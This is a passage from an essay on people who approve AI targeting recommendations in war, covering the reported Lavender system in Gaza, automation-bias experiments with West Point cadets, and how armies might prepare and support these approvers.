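If a machine has mistaken a farmer for a fighter, similar software screening the footage may make the same mistake and report her body as a dead fighter's. A person has to watch the footage to find such mistakes. It seems better to share that work among people who have agreed to do it, and to give them breaks, than to leave it to whoever is on shift.

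### Twenty seconds for each target

The person who approves a machine's recommendation may be the most likely to become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. The most disputed example is Lavender, Israel's system for marking people as suspected militants.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on statements by six Israeli intelligence officers (Spanish edition in Cuadernos de Beauchef, 2024). The system had reportedly listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as targets (Democracy Now!). Abraham wrote that early in the war the army let officers adopt these lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending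 about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that he was male, although they knew that the machine made errors in about 10% of cases.

A check like that would catch a woman the machine had marked by mistake, but not a man with only a loose connection to a militant group. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The 10% figure also counts only people wrongly marked, so it leaves out many of the civilians in danger. The Conversation describes another system, reportedly called Where's Daddy?, that alerted the military when marked men went home, often to their families.

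The army rejected much of this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources (Fortune, 2024) and told the Guardian that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives. In a response reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it said its rules required analysts to "conduct independent examinations" to verify targets.

More has come out since, though not enough to settle the matter. In December 2024 the Washington Post, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that Lavender gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. That is hard to reconcile with what the army told the Guardian. The Post also reported that an analyst vets the recommendations of the army's systems and an officer must approve them. The army told the Post, in the version published by the NZ Herald, that its tools had reduced collateral damage and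 made the process more accurate. Earlier that year, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, had concluded that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Post's investigation and think the early reports that approvers had only seconds were probably wrong. They think the results reflected the cut-off that Israeli commanders accepted. The evidence now seems fairly strong that there was a score and that a human had to approve. The 20-second and 10% figures still rest on what Abraham's sources told him. A rule that an officer must sign doesn't determine how long he takes, so both sides could be right about different units or weeks.

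### Giving in to wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues also ran an experiment on how readily future officers accept bad advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

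When the picture showed everything they needed and the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, and the other group 18.2%. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The article also gives lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which appear to include rounds where the advice was right. The cadets' military training may explain why they did better, but the study couldn't establish that.

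The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's, an advantage that many approvers lack. An officer working through a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. The 8.3% also leaves out cadets whose wrong answers the machine confirmed, since they had no reason to change them.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). In the earlier study of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), people who had done best during practice changed their answers about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still in testing. Trusting the label is sensible if it is accurate, but an army that certifies a machine gives every approver a reason to look less closely. Kahn and colleagues cite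 a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate machines than with those whose accuracy varied. So as the machine improves, the approver may get worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

Other experiments give much higher figures. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), which was not about war, some participants who had never used AI read a written explanation of its advice. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 73.3% of the time and from a wrong answer to a correct one 76.7% of the time, so the explanations persuaded them almost as often when the advice was bad as when it was good.

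Trained officers would probably defer less than that. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this kind of deference and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of deference was much weaker for specialists doing something close to their real work.

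Suppose an approver could recognise all 18 of the civilians that machine A proposes to attack if he looked for himself. One or two of them would die if he gave in to the machine as often as the cadets did, and about 13 if he gave in as often as the newcomers who read explanations. Nobody in these experiments was approving an attack, so the true number could fall outside that range.

People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues mention the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. They also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, but this is poor evidence of distrust because the figure seems to include cadets who had agreed with the machine from the start.

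### The hurried approver

If an officer has 20 seconds for each name and approves 500 men from a list on which 10% are errors, about 50 of them will be the wrong people, and he will have had no time to find out which. If one of the 50 was a schoolteacher, investigators will find the officer's name on the approval. The teacher's widow may hold him responsible, and he can tell her only that the machine had marked her husband.

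The other 450 were fighters, but he can't be sure that any particular one was. The soldier who shot the bomber at least knows there was a bomb. This officer may lie awake over an entirely correct killing because he never saw the evidence that justified it.

He provides little of what people wanted from a human decider, for the same reasons as the approver with 45 seconds for each target. He may have saved a few civilians if he caught any of the machine's errors, but mostly he has given the army someone to blame. Citing his signature as proof that a human made the decision would be dishonest.

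The army should either give a soldier enough time and information to judge, or stop calling him the decider. If a dozen missiles are approaching a ship and nobody can assess them all, the commander who switched on the automatic mode made the decision, and the record should name her rather than the sailor who happened to be at the screen.

### What armies owe the people who decide

An army that keeps people in the decision, as the agreement rule does, should prepare them for it. Alexander argues that autonomous weapons call for more training in moral decisions, and proposes adding dilemmas involving AI to exercises and holding regular discussions in units. The exercises should include machines that give wrong answers with high confidence, since an approver who has only seen a machine succeed has little reason to doubt it. Approvers should also know the machine's error rate in the kind of place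 where they will use it, and what its mistakes usually look like.

Preparation won't help an operator much if he has no time. Devitt thinks a person is morally responsible for a decision only if he knows the situation, is free to choose and is able to act on his choice. She proposes asking operators, before an army fields a system, when they felt responsible, free and capable, and what changed when they stopped feeling that way. If an approver says he felt responsible throughout but never free to say no, the army has found a moral crumple zone before fielding the system. It could then lower the number of targets per hour or add a second approver. Devitt also draws on workplace safety research, which finds that demanding jobs strain people more when they have little control over them.

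Sharing responsibility can help as long as it doesn't excuse everyone. The commander who set the cut-off and the engineers who tested the machine should attend the review of a mistaken killing, alongside the approver, and explain their parts in it. This would support the approver better than a secret vote, because he would hear others say which parts of the failure were theirs. After a correct killing, it would also help if someone who had seen the intelligence told him why the man was a target. Secrecy will sometimes prevent this, but secrecy shouldn't be the default.

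Some people will need care afterwards, however well the army prepared them. Alexander recommends involving chaplains and mental health staff in decisions about these weapons before, during and after their use. He cites the US Air Force, which places both in its drone units, as a model. Care must remain available for years because, he notes, people who felt detached at the time may think about what they did long after they leave the service. It must also reach people who never fired a weapon. An officer who released a machine may honestly say no when a doctor asks whether she has killed anyone, so the doctor should also ask what the machine did.
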